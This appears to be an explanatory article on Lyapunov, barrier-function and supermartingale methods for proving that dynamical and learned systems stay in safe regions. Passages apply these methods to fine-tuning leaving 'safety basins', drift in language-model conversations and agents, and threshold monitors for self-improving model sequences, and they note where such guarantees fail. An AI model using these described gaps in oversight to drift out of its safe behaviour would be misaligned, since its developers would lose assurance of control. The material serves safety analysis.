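# Lyapunov and potential-function arguments that a learned system stays in a safe region: conditions, limits and failure modes

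## What is a Lyapunov argument, and what does it claim about a learned system?

A Lyapunov argument is a way of proving that a changing system stays within bounds without working out the path it takes. The argument assigns a number to each state the system can be in. If that number can never rise past a certain level, the system can never reach a state with a higher number. Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician, set out the method in his 1892 doctoral thesis, *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion*. Control engineers took it up during the Cold War for aerospace guidance, and researchers now apply it to neural networks that control machines. A smaller and more tentative body of work applies similar reasoning to the training of networks, to conversations with language models and to AI systems that help build their successors.

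A Lyapunov argument is usually illustrated with a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and stays there, as in the University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?*, an article on checking the AI controllers of vehicles and power grids. Friction drains the ball's energy and nothing puts any back, so we know, without computing its path, that the ball cannot climb higher than its present energy would carry it. Tedrake (2024) makes the same point with a pendulum in *Underactuated Robotics*, his course notes at MIT. The pendulum's equation of motion has no practical closed-form solution, but friction changes its energy at the rate −b·ω², which is never positive (ω is the angular speed and b > 0 is the strength of the friction). The reasoning would work just as well with a quantity other than energy, which is why the method is used so widely outside mechanics.

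### The basic argument

Let time run in steps t = 0, 1, 2, and so on. The *state* x(t) is everything about the system that determines, apart from noise, what it does next. For the ball this means position and velocity together, since a ball at rest at the bottom and a ball shooting through the bottom have different futures. The *update rule* f turns each state into the next one:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)).

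The *safe region* S is the set of states that someone has judged acceptable. The *potential*, or Lyapunov function, assigns each state x a non-negative number V(x), meant to measure distance from the desired states. All states with V(x) ≤ c form the *level set* at c. An *invariant set* is one that the system never leaves once inside.

The argument then takes three lines:

1. The system starts with V(x(0)) ≤ c.
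2. V never rises: V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) for every state x in the level set at c.
3. Every state with V(x) ≤ c lies in S.

So the system stays in S forever. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, write the core of the proof as the chain V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(t−1)) ≤ … ≤ V(x(0)) ≤ c. Lines 1 and 2 imply that the system stays inside the level set, and line 3 places that set within the safe region. Nearly all the work is in proving line 2, which must hold for every state in the level set, including states nobody has observed.

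A system with a single number as its state shows the whole thing at work. Take

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t), with safe region |x| ≤ 10 and V(x) = x².

One step gives V(x(t+1)) = (0.9·x(t))² = 0.81·V(x(t)), so V falls by 19 percent at each step. With c = 100, the level set is exactly the safe region. A system that starts at the edge, x = 10, moves to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29, while V falls from 100 to 81, 65.61 and about 53.1. After 22 steps, x is below 1. If 1.1 replaces 0.9, V grows by a factor of 1.21 at every step, so line 2 fails everywhere except at zero, and a system that starts at 9.5 leaves the region in one step, reaching 10.45. The example generalizes to systems whose state is a list of numbers that each update multiplies by a matrix A. For these systems, Bof and colleagues show that a strictly falling quadratic potential exists exactly when every eigenvalue of A has absolute value below 1.

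### Staying and converging

The system in the example stays within |x| ≤ 10 and also approaches zero, but a system can stay in a region without converging. Under x(t+1) = −x(t), the potential x² never changes, so from any nonzero start the system stays in the level set where it starts but flips sign forever. Textbooks call a resting point *stable* if the system stays within any chosen distance of it, provided it starts close enough, and *asymptotically stable* if the system also converges to it. For a continuous potential V that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, Bof and colleagues show that the point is stable if V never rises and asymptotically stable if V strictly falls.

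Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, relate this to a distinction from computer science between safety, which means that bad things do not happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually happen. Staying in a region is a safety property, and convergence is a liveness property. They add that the Lyapunov conditions are stronger than safety requires, because they make every smaller level set invariant too. For example, the update x(t+1) = 10 − |x(t)| never leaves |x| ≤ 10 if it starts there, even though V = x² rises from 1 to 81 when x goes from 1 to 9, before x returns to 1.

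A *barrier function*, a function B that separates safe from unsafe states, is a better tool for that kind of system. *LLM2Cert* (2026), in which a language model proposes such functions and formal tools verify them, gives both conditions in discrete time. The condition for convergence is that V(f(x)) ≤ ρ·V(x) for some ρ between 0 and 1, and the condition for staying in the safe region is that B(f(x)) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0. With B(x) = 100 − x², the running example meets both conditions (ρ is 0.81), while the bouncing system meets only the second.

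A Lyapunov argument can prove that a system stays in a region even when nobody knows where the system would come to rest. Tedrake gives a continuous-time example, dx/dt = −x + x³ + α, where α is an unknown constant between −1/4 and 1/4 that shifts the resting point. With V = ½x², the set V ≤ 1/3 is invariant for every such α, but the much smaller set V < 1/32 is not. The ideal state of a learned system may be impossible to write down, so a guarantee that the system stays in a region is often the most we can hope for.

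### Noise

Real systems rarely follow their update rule exactly. The running example therefore gets a random term w(t):

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + w(t).

The *expectation* E[w] is the average of the possible values of w, weighted by their probabilities. The *variance* is the expected squared distance of w from that average. The *conditional expectation* E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t)] is the average value of V after the next step, given the current state x(t).

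Suppose w is +2 or −2 with equal probability, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 4. From x = 10, the next state is 11 or 7, so V becomes 121 or 49, with an average of 85. The potential falls on average, from 100 to 85, even though the step takes the system out of the safe region half the time. In general, if w has mean zero whatever the current state, E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t)] equals 0.81·x(t)² plus the variance of w. Line 2 of the argument no longer holds as written, but a statement about averages can replace it. The theory of supermartingales, which are random sequences that are never expected to rise, is used to work out how much that weaker statement proves.

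### Four things called "the learned system"

A Lyapunov argument applies to the specific state and update it defines. These can differ greatly across work on AI, and a proof for one choice of state and update does not carry over to another.

| System | State | Update | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controller running a machine | Positions and speeds of the machine | One time step under the controller's commands | A function of the machine's state, often itself a network |
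| Weights during training | The weights, plus whatever the optimiser stores | One training step | Loss, distance from reference weights, or measured unsafety |
| Conversation or agent run | The history so far, plus tools and other participants | One turn or action | Measured departure from reference behaviour |
| Sequence of models | The current model and the process that builds the next | Production of a successor | Measured departure from the intended aims |

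The argument fits the controller best, because its weights no longer change and the physics is known, at least approximately. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train one network π to issue commands and another to serve as V, and test the pair on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking task. The state updates as x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))). They check that V falls throughout a box of states, then find the lowest value c* that V takes among the states just outside the box that a single step might reach. Any level set with c below c* is invariant, because V would have to be at least c* for the state to leave the box, and V has only decreased. Near the resting point the decrease becomes too small to check reliably, so they exclude a small neighbourhood around it, and the numerical check does not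 establish convergence to the exact point.

During training, the state is the network's weights θ. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) treats plain gradient descent as the repeated update θ → θ − a·∇L(θ), where L is the loss and a the learning rate. The loss is the obvious candidate for the potential, but it can rise even when training converges, as Hofmann's simplest model shows. This model has a single weight x and loss ¼(x² − 1)². Up to a learning rate of about 0.828, every step lowers the loss, for all starting points from which the weight converges to a minimum. Between 0.828 and 1, the weight still converges, but some steps raise the loss. At a = 0.9, for example, a step from 1.27 lands at about 0.57 and raises the loss from 0.094 to 0.114. A potential that sometimes rises therefore does not show that a system is unstable, since it may be the wrong potential. Above 1, the minimum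 stops attracting. At a = 1.1, a weight that starts near 1 ends up alternating between about 0.815 and 1.116, so it stays within a fixed interval without converging. Past a = 2, the weight can escape such an interval.

Low loss is also not the same as safe behaviour, so some researchers measure unsafety directly. Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that random changes to the weights of popular open models leave their safety intact within a neighbourhood they call a "safety basin". *AsFT* (2025), a fine-tuning method, defines the basin as the nearby weights at which a measure such as the success rate of attacks stays below a threshold, which makes it a level set, taken along two random directions. Nothing pushes the weights back towards the middle of the basin, and Peng and colleagues show that fine-tuning can move models out of it. A level set is invariant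 only if every update that starts inside it also ends inside it, and fine-tuning updates follow a different function from the one that defines the basin. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) bounds the loss of safety by the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, which would guarantee that the model stays in a safe region if something also limited that distance.

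In a conversation the weights are fixed again and the history changes. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measures at each turn a divergence D between a model's word probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1; D is zero when the two agree. It fits the change in D from one turn to the next as a + b·D plus noise. The running example has the same form, with a = 0 and b = −0.1. A negative b means that high values tend to come down, and D then hovers around −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, this level was 20.4, or 17.6 when reminders of the goal were inserted, both well above zero. It is uncertain whether D really stays near this level, because measurement error alone produces a negative b, since an unusually high reading tends to precede a lower one, and the controlled task lasted only eight turns. D is also not the state, because two histories with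 the same D can continue very differently.

The state has to include whatever helps determine the system's next move, which for a language-model agent can include other speakers. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave language-model agents a stance on a contested policy issue. Alone, every agent in the five models tested kept its side for 20 rounds. In discussion, agents running on gpt-4.1 kept their opinion clusters apart, while those on gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5 abandoned them. A proof about the solitary agent would have left out the other speakers' influence. One can also estimate a potential V from an agent's observed behaviour, as *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) does by choosing the V that the recorded transitions violate least. Some transitions may still violate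 that V, so the result describes a tendency and does not supply line 2.

With a sequence of models, even the update rule is hard to specify. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) put a language model through repeated cycles of self-improvement and score each cycle with an index of changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and output distribution. A run stops if the index passes a threshold, which was 0.44 in their experiments. The index serves as an *alignment potential*, a potential meant to measure how far a system's aims or behaviour are from what its developers intend. But the stopping rule acts only after a cycle has crossed the threshold, whereas line 2 would have to rule out the crossing beforehand. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) represents the update as a function Φ that maps a machine's program to the program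 of its self-modified successor, and examines whether a verified guarantee still holds after the update. It allows Φ to be any computable function defined on every program, and obtains undecidability results at that level of generality. Anyone who wants a Lyapunov argument here must first restrict Φ to modifications whose effect on V they can bound.

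## What must be true before a falling potential proves that a system stays in a region?

Without noise, the three-line argument from the previous section is a complete proof that if V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) at every state x with V(x) ≤ c, and all these states lie in the safe region S, then a path that starts among them stays in S forever. Neither f nor V has to be continuous, and the system does not need a resting point. The result still holds if V rises at some of these states, as long as it never exceeds c.

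To prove convergence, Bof and colleagues require a strictly falling V and an update rule that stretches small distances by at most a bounded factor. For convergence from every starting point, V must also grow without bound as the state moves farther away.

### How a system escapes when a condition fails

**The level set reaches outside the safe region.** Let the state be a pair of numbers, with the update

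(x, y) → (0.5·x + 3·y, 0.5·y),

and let the safe region be |x| ≤ 10 and |y| ≤ 10. The potential V = x² + 20·y² falls at every state except zero. Yet a system that starts at (0, 10) moves to (30, 5), far outside the region, while V falls from 2000 to 1400. The level set at 2000 includes states with |x| as high as 44.7, so the fall in V rules out very little. The largest level set that fits inside the safe region is V ≤ 100, and on the line x = 0 it extends only to |y| ≈ 2.2. Some paths that start outside this ellipse leave the safe region and others don't, and this V cannot tell them apart.

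A level set can also consist of separate pieces. Let V(x) be the smaller of x² and (x − 20)², so that the level set at 4 is the interval from −2 to 2 plus the interval from 18 to 22. Let the update send x to 20 + 0.9·x if x ≤ 10, and to 20 + 0.9·(x − 20) otherwise. V never rises, but a system at 1 jumps to 20.9, which is in the other interval. A continuous-time system could not do this, because its path would have to pass through x = 10, where V is 100. The stability proof in Bof and colleagues keeps only the part of the level set near the resting point and assumes without proof that no step lands in another part. Their theorem is still true, because a continuous update moves states close to a resting point only a short way, but anyone who uses a level set that extends far from the resting point has to check for other pieces.

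**The potential can fall while the state grows without bound.** Mei and Bullo (2017), in *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, discuss an update with resting points at 0 and 1, one version of which is x → x·(x + 1)/2. If the state starts between 0 and 1, it tends to 0. If it starts at 2, it goes to 3, 6, 21 and 231. The function V(x) = x/(1 + x²) on the non-negative numbers is zero only at 0 and never rises under this update, but its values along the escaping path are 0.4, 0.3, 0.16 and 0.05. V is small for very large x as well as for very small x, so the level set at 0.4 contains everything from 2 upwards. If V tends to infinity as |x| does, every level set is bounded and the state cannot escape this way. Textbooks call such a V *radially unbounded*; Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, traces the condition to Barbashin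 and Krasovskii in the 1950s. The condition is unnecessary if the level set is already known to lie inside a bounded safe region.

**Someone checks the decrease at some states only.** Change the running example to

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + 20·sin²(π·x(t)).

The sine term is zero at whole numbers, so V = x² falls at all twenty nonzero integers between −10 and 10, and a test at those points would pass. From 10 the system moves to 9 and then 8.1, just as before, but the next two steps take it to 9.2 and then 15.2, outside the tested range. Testing more points cannot rule out such an escape unless we also know how much V(f(x)) − V(x) can change between neighbouring points.

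**The step is too large.** Under the continuous-time flow dx/dt = −x, the loss x²/2 always falls. Gradient descent approximates this flow in discrete steps. With step size a, the update is x → (1 − a)·x, which multiplies the loss by (1 − a)². At a = 2.5 the factor is 2.25, and a system that starts at x = 1 passes x = 10 on its sixth step. The loss falls only if a is between 0 and 2. For a steeper loss h·x²/2 the upper limit is 2/h, so a step size that is safe in one part of a curved loss can be unsafe in another.

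A potential that stays constant in a continuous flow can grow when discrete steps approximate the flow, however small the steps are. Motion around a circle, dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, keeps V = x² + y² constant. If straight steps of size a replace this motion, each step multiplies V by 1 + a². With a = 0.1, a system that starts at distance 5 from the centre is more than 10 away after 140 steps. The flow never decreases V, so nothing offsets the error from each step. A simulation or training algorithm that only approximates a continuous flow therefore needs its own check.

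### Potentials that do not always fall

A potential that stays constant over a step from some states can still prove convergence if the system cannot remain among those states. Take the update (x, y) → (y, 0.5·x) with V = x² + y². Each step lowers V by 0.75·x², so V does not change when x = 0. But a system at (0, 8) moves to (8, 0), and the next step lowers V. The path continues to (0, 4), (4, 0) and (0, 2). From (0, 8) onward, V takes the values 64, 64, 16, 16 and 4.

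LaSalle's invariance principle generalizes this argument. Let E be the set of states where V does not change over one step, and let M be the largest subset of E that the update f maps exactly onto itself. If f and V are continuous, V never increases and the path is bounded, then the path approaches M. In the example, E is the line x = 0. Every point on that line except the origin leaves it on the next step, so M contains only the origin and the system converges to it. For the pendulum with friction, energy momentarily stops falling whenever the angular speed is zero, as at the top of each swing. The pendulum can remain motionless only when hanging down or balanced upright, so M consists of those two resting states.

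As Bof and colleagues point out, V does not have to be positive here, and M can be a whole set of resting points or a cycle. This makes the result weaker. For the sign-flipping update x(t+1) = −x(t), M is the entire line, so we learn nothing from the principle about where the path goes. A separate reason to require a bounded path is that an unbounded one may not approach M. In the update from Mei and Bullo, with V = x/(1 + x²), M consists of 0 and 1, and the path that starts at 2 approaches neither.

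### Barrier functions

In continuous time, a path can leave a region only through its boundary, so behaviour deep inside the region may not matter for proving that the system stays there. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo gave an exact condition in the 1940s. If the region is the set of states with h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a smooth function, then it is invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every state with h(x) = 0.

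Nagumo's theorem has two side conditions that are easy to overlook. The first is that the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary. Ames and colleagues stress this condition and note that an earlier statement of the main theorem on control barrier functions left it out. For example, let the safe region be x ≤ 0, let the system move steadily to the right with dx/dt = 1, and take h = −x³. Then dh/dt = −3·x², which is zero at the boundary, so h meets the theorem's condition on dh/dt even though the system leaves the region. The second side condition, which *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) includes in its version of the theorem, is that each starting state has only one possible path. The equation dx/dt = 3·x^(2/3) gives speed zero at x = 0, so a system that starts there can stay at the boundary, but it can also follow x(t) = t³, which solves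 the same equation and leaves the region.

In discrete time, a state can jump across the boundary without landing on it. Suppose the safe region is |x| ≤ 10, and an update sends x to x + 4 when |x| ≤ 9 and to 0.9·x when |x| is between 9 and 10. The system moves inwards near both ends of the region, but it jumps from 8.5 to 12.5, which is outside. This is why the discrete condition in the previous section, B(f(x)) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0, applies to every state in the region. If no step moves the state farther than d, it is enough to check the states within distance d of the boundary.

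Engineers usually extend the condition inwards even in continuous time, because a rule that applies only on the boundary is difficult to implement, as *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains. The extended condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(h) = h, for example, h can shrink no faster than e^(−t), so it never reaches zero in finite time if it starts above zero. Far from the boundary the system may move towards it quickly, and it has to slow down as it gets close. Outside the region h is negative, so the same inequality makes h rise, and a system that an unexpected push has knocked out of the region heads back. Ames and colleagues report that this costs no generality for a closed and bounded region whose h has a nonzero gradient on the boundary: if a controller exists that keeps the system inside, then h meets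 the condition for some α.

| Function | Condition in discrete time | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Potential that never rises | V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) throughout a level set inside the safe region | The system stays in that level set, and in any smaller one it enters |
| Potential that strictly falls | V(f(x)) < V(x) away from the resting point, with f and V continuous and the level set bounded | The system stays and also converges |
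| Barrier function | B(f(x)) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0 | The system stays in the safe region, but may wander anywhere in it |

### Systems that keep changing

So far f has been fixed. If someone retrains a neural controller every month, f changes every month, and a separate stability proof for each version does not cover the sequence. Two updates are enough to show this:

A: (x, y) → (2·y, 0)  
B: (x, y) → (0, 2·x)

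Applying either map twice in a row sends every state to (0, 0). Alternating the two from (1, 0), starting with B, sends the state to (0, 2), then (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0).

Each update has its own potential: V_A = x² + 5·y² falls under A, and V_B = 5·x² + y² falls under B. When the updates alternate, B lowers V_B from 5 to 4, but V_A is 20 at the new state. A then lowers V_A to 16, but by then V_B is 80. Every step lowers its own potential, yet the system diverges because switching to the other potential raises the value by more than the step lowered it.

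The argument holds for any order of updates if the subsystems share a *common Lyapunov function*, which *Flexible-step MPC for Switched Linear Systems with No Quadratic Common Lyapunov Function* (2024) defines as a single V that decreases under all of them. A and B cannot have a radially unbounded one, because it would have to decrease along the sequence 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on.

The same thing happens in continuous time. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses these two systems:

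1. dx/dt = −0.2·x − 2·y, dy/dt = x − 0.2·y
2. dx/dt = −0.2·x − y, dy/dt = 2·x − 0.2·y

On its own, each system spirals into the origin along ellipses, which are wide for system 1 and tall for system 2. Switching at the axes, so that each quarter turn runs outward along the longer direction, can make the distance from the origin grow. The shape of the ellipse multiplies the distance by √2 and damping reduces it by only about 20 percent, so it grows by about 13 percent per quarter turn. But the paper allows a switch from system 1 to system 2 only near (0, −2) and back only near (2, 0). Under that rule, its training algorithm finds a pair of linked potentials, one per system, for a disc of radius 6 that excludes a small area around the origin. Restricting when the system may switch can therefore remove the need for a common potential.

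Failing to find a common potential of a particular shape does not prove that a switched system is unstable. *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* (2023) describes a 1999 example by Dayawansa and Martin in which two linear systems are stable under every switching order but have no common quadratic potential. Even under the worst possible switching, which always chooses the system that points further outward, the state is closer to the origin after one full turn, and this proves stability.

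### Bounded disturbances

Now let something push the running example at every step:

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.5.

This argument holds for any sequence of pushes, including the worst one, so it doesn't depend on probabilities. From anywhere in |x| ≤ 10, the next state is at most 0.9·10 + 0.5 = 9.5 from zero, so the safe region is invariant. An interval |x| ≤ r is invariant exactly when 0.9·r + 0.5 ≤ r, which means r ≥ 5. The smallest such interval is therefore |x| ≤ 5, and a constant push of 0.5 brings the system arbitrarily close to its edge.

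V = x² no longer falls everywhere. At x = 0, a push can raise it from 0 to 0.25. V still falls whenever |x| > 5, whatever the push, and it cannot rise above 25 when |x| ≤ 5. The theorem still applies, because V may rise inside a level set as long as it does not exceed the level that bounds the set. A system that starts in the safe region stays there under pushes of size up to 1. A constant push of 1.01 would move x towards 10.1 and eventually out of the region. Normally distributed noise has no largest push, so no bounded interval is invariant under it.

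To see how the bound depends on the push, let W be the largest value of |w|. Each step gives |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.9·|x(t)| + W, and repeating this gives

|x(t)| ≤ 0.9^t·|x(0)| + W·(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) ≤ 0.9^t·|x(0)| + 10·W.

The effect of the starting point dies out, and what remains is proportional to the largest push. *Input-to-state stability*, a notion that the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, is the general form:

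|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(W).

Here β grows with the initial distance and shrinks to zero over time, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. A potential that falls whenever the state is large compared with the disturbance is enough to prove such a bound.

A system that is stable without disturbances can still grow without limit under bounded ones. Consider x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + w(t)·x(t), where the disturbance w(t) multiplies the state and |w(t)| ≤ 0.5. Without the disturbance, the state shrinks by 10% at each step and approaches zero. But a constant w = 0.2 raises the factor from 0.9 to 1.1, so the state grows without limit from any nonzero start. Testing only the undisturbed system would not reveal this growth.

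### Does a stable system always have a potential?

Every invariant set has a potential that never rises. Let V be 0 on the set and 1 outside it, so that the invariant set is the level set of V at 0. This V is useless for proving invariance, because writing it down requires already knowing which set is invariant.

*Converse theorems* provide better-behaved potentials for stable systems. Kellett's survey follows them from Lyapunov, who proved the linear case himself, to José Luis Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil, who showed in the 1950s that a system whose resting point attracts every path in a uniform way has an infinitely smooth potential. One common construction adds up the squared distance along the entire future path. For x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) this gives

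V(x) = x² + 0.81·x² + 0.81²·x² + … ≈ 5.26·x².

Each step removes the first term of the sum, so V falls by exactly x². But computing the sum requires knowing the future path, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The guarantee is also weaker for systems that stay near a resting point without converging to it. Kellett notes that such a system may have no potential that depends on the state alone, even if its equation of motion does not change with time.

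A system may have a potential outside the family being searched. *SLyM* (2026), which uses a language model to propose the terms of a potential, starts from the fact that a stable polynomial system need not have a polynomial potential. Amir Ali Ahmadi and colleagues published a small example in 2011, the system dx/dt = −x + x·y, dy/dt = −y. The function ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that every path converges to zero. But when y starts large, x first grows by a factor that is exponential in y, and the level sets of a polynomial cannot accommodate that growth. Restricting the search to polynomials of a fixed degree does not make it easy, because even checking whether a polynomial of degree four is ever negative is NP-hard (*Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, 2013).

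No algorithm can decide whether a resting point is stable for every system of polynomial equations with rational coefficients. Vladimir Arnold asked in 1976 whether such an algorithm existed, and Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved that it does not. Two AI models, ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, produced the proof, and a computer has checked it. The proof takes a suitable computer program and, for each input n, builds a polynomial system whose resting point is stable exactly when the program halts on n. An algorithm that decided stability would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. Korda obtained the result for systems with as few as five state variables.

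Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, extended this to convergence from every starting point, even when every term of the equations has degree three. Every stable system of this kind has a potential of a known rational form, so a program that tries one degree after another will eventually find it. If the system is unstable, the program runs forever, and the user can never tell whether to keep waiting.

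The same limit applies to neural controllers. Korda's *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every linear system controlled by a ReLU network, whether all paths converge to zero. A ReLU network is built from units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. The proof uses an older result about linear systems whose state variables are clipped at −1 and 1, since a small ReLU network can reproduce this clipping. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for linear model predictive control, a standard industrial method that plans a few steps ahead at each time step.

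These theorems rule out a procedure that works for every system, but proofs about particular systems are still possible. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained a transformer to propose potentials and checked them with a separate program. This method found valid potentials for 10.1 percent of randomly generated polynomial systems, against 2.1 percent for the best existing method, and for 12.7 percent of non-polynomial systems, for which no algorithm was available. The remaining systems may be unstable, or the search may have missed a potential.

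## With noise, what does a potential that falls on average prove?

Under normally distributed noise, nobody can prove that a system is certain to stay in a bounded region. A proof can still limit the probability that the system leaves. The requirement that V never rises gives way to the *mean-decrease condition*:

E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t)] ≤ V(x(t)).

With noise, V may rise on some steps, as long as its average over the possible next states is no higher than its present value. A random sequence is a *supermartingale* if its expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. If the two are always equal, it is also a *martingale*. A gambler's money is a martingale in a fair game and a supermartingale in a game that favours the house.

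If V starts at V0, the condition implies that E[V(x(t))] ≤ V0 at every later step. This bounds only the average of V, and two classical inequalities are needed to turn it into a statement about leaving a region.

### From an average to a probability

Suppose that V is at least c with probability p at some fixed step. These outcomes alone contribute at least c·p to the average of V, and the other outcomes cannot subtract anything because V is never negative. So c·p is at most E[V], which gives *Markov's inequality*:

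P(V(x(t)) ≥ c) ≤ E[V(x(t))]/c ≤ V0/c.

For example, with V0 = 4 and c = 100, the chance that V is 100 or more at step 50 is at most 4 percent.

This doesn't limit the chance of leaving at some point along the way, because different paths may leave at different times. Adding up the 4 percent over 100 steps gives a useless 400 percent. In 1939, Jean Ville proved a bound that avoids this sum. *Ville's inequality* states that a non-negative supermartingale that starts at V0 has a probability of at most V0/c of *ever* reaching c.

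The proof follows V until it first reaches c, then freezes it at its current value. The frozen sequence is still a supermartingale, since it either moves as V does or stays put, so its average at any step T is at most V0. If V has reached c by step T, the frozen value is at least c, even if V has fallen since. By Markov's inequality, the chance that V has reached c by step T is therefore at most V0/c. This bound is the same for every T, so it also limits the chance that V ever reaches c. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024) give a proof along these lines in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*.

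To apply the inequality to a safe region S, we choose c so that V ≥ c everywhere outside S. The mean-decrease condition then needs to hold only at states with V < c, because the frozen sequence stays constant once V reaches c.

Without further assumptions, no better bound is possible. If V starts at 1, jumps to 40 with probability 1/40 and otherwise drops to 0, and then stays there, its average remains 1 and it reaches 40 with probability exactly 1/40. The same probability arises with small steps. A gambler who starts with one coin and bets one coin at a time on fair tosses, until he has 40 coins or none, reaches 40 with probability 1/40. The bound requires V to stay nonnegative. If the gambler can borrow without limit, his money is still a martingale, but it reaches 40 at some time with probability one.

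The bound also depends on which V we choose. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, studies a population model in continuous time,

dX = −X dt + (√2/2)·X dW,

where dW stands for normally distributed noise that acts at every instant. Suppose X starts at 0.9 and the safe region is X < 1. With V = x², which falls on average, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 1 to 0.81. With V = x⁵, whose average doesn't change, the limit is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and this is the exact probability.

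### Noise that does not fade

The noise in the population model is proportional to X, so it disappears at zero. Similarly, in any system that meets the mean-decrease condition everywhere, noise cannot move the system away from the resting point. Suppose V is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. At the resting point, the condition requires the average of the next V to be at most zero. Since V is never negative, the next V must be zero with probability one, so the system stays there.

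The running example with constant noise fails this test, because any push away from x = 0 raises V. For such systems there is a weaker form of the condition, which allows an average rise of up to k per step:

E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t)] ≤ V(x(t)) + k.

Control researchers call a sequence with this property a *c-martingale*, where c is the constant written here as k. According to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), most existing certificates for noisy systems are based on this idea, which goes back to Harold Kushner's work in the 1960s.

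To get a bound over T steps, add the rises still to come to the present potential. The sum V(x(t)) + k·(T − t) is non-negative up to step T. Its second term falls by k at each step, which offsets the most that V can rise on average, so the sum is a supermartingale. It starts at V0 + k·T, and it is at least c whenever V is. Ville's inequality then gives

P(V reaches c within T steps) ≤ (V0 + k·T)/c.

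The bound grows with the horizon, and once k·T reaches c it is useless.

Suppose the noise in x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + w(t) has mean zero and variance 0.25, and the system starts at x = 0. Each step multiplies the average of V = x² by 0.81 and adds 0.25, so the average rises from 0 towards the m that solves m = 0.81·m + 0.25, which is 0.25/0.19 ≈ 1.32. By Markov's inequality, the chance that |x| is above 10 at any one late step is at most 1.32/100, or about 1.3 percent. For the whole path we can take k = 0.25, because V rises by at most 0.25 on average in each step. The chance that |x| goes above 10 at some point within 100 steps is then at most 25/100, or 25 percent. Over 400 steps the bound reaches 100 percent and no longer limits the risk.

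Only the variance of the noise entered this calculation, so the bound has to cover every distribution with that variance. These can behave very differently:

| Noise with mean 0 and variance 0.25 | Chance of leaving the safe region within 100 steps |
|---|---|
| +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability | Zero |
| Normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5 | Less than one in a trillion |
| Usually 0, but just over 10 in either direction on about 1 step in 400 | About 22 percent |

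The system never gets beyond |x| = 5 under the first kind of noise, as proved in the previous section. Under the third kind, the 25 percent bound is close to the true value.

The calculation above ignores the factor 0.81, which pulls V down strongly when V is large. Cosner and colleagues restate a bound by Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan that uses this pull. For the running example it becomes

1 − (1 − V0/c)·(1 − k/c)^T,

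which is 22 percent over 100 steps and 63 percent over 400. Noise of the third kind leaves the region with almost exactly these probabilities, so variance alone cannot give a better bound for a start at zero. Even this bound tends to 100 percent as T grows.

### Using more than the variance

Suppose we know that the noise in the running example is normal. We can then calculate the average of other functions of the next state, and use them as potentials:

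| Potential | Largest average rise per step (k) | Value at the edge of the safe region (c) | Bound over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.25 | 100 | 25 percent |
| x⁴ | 1.26 | 10,000 | 1.3 percent |
| e^(0.2·x²) | 0.054 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | About 1 in 75 million |

All three bounds come from the same formula. A potential that grows faster towards the edge gives a much smaller bound, provided its average rise per step stays small, but to check this we need to know more about the noise. For x⁴ we need the average of w⁴, and for the exponential we need the tails of w to fall off about as fast as those of a normal distribution. With the exponential, the bound is only about 0.01 percent even over a million steps.

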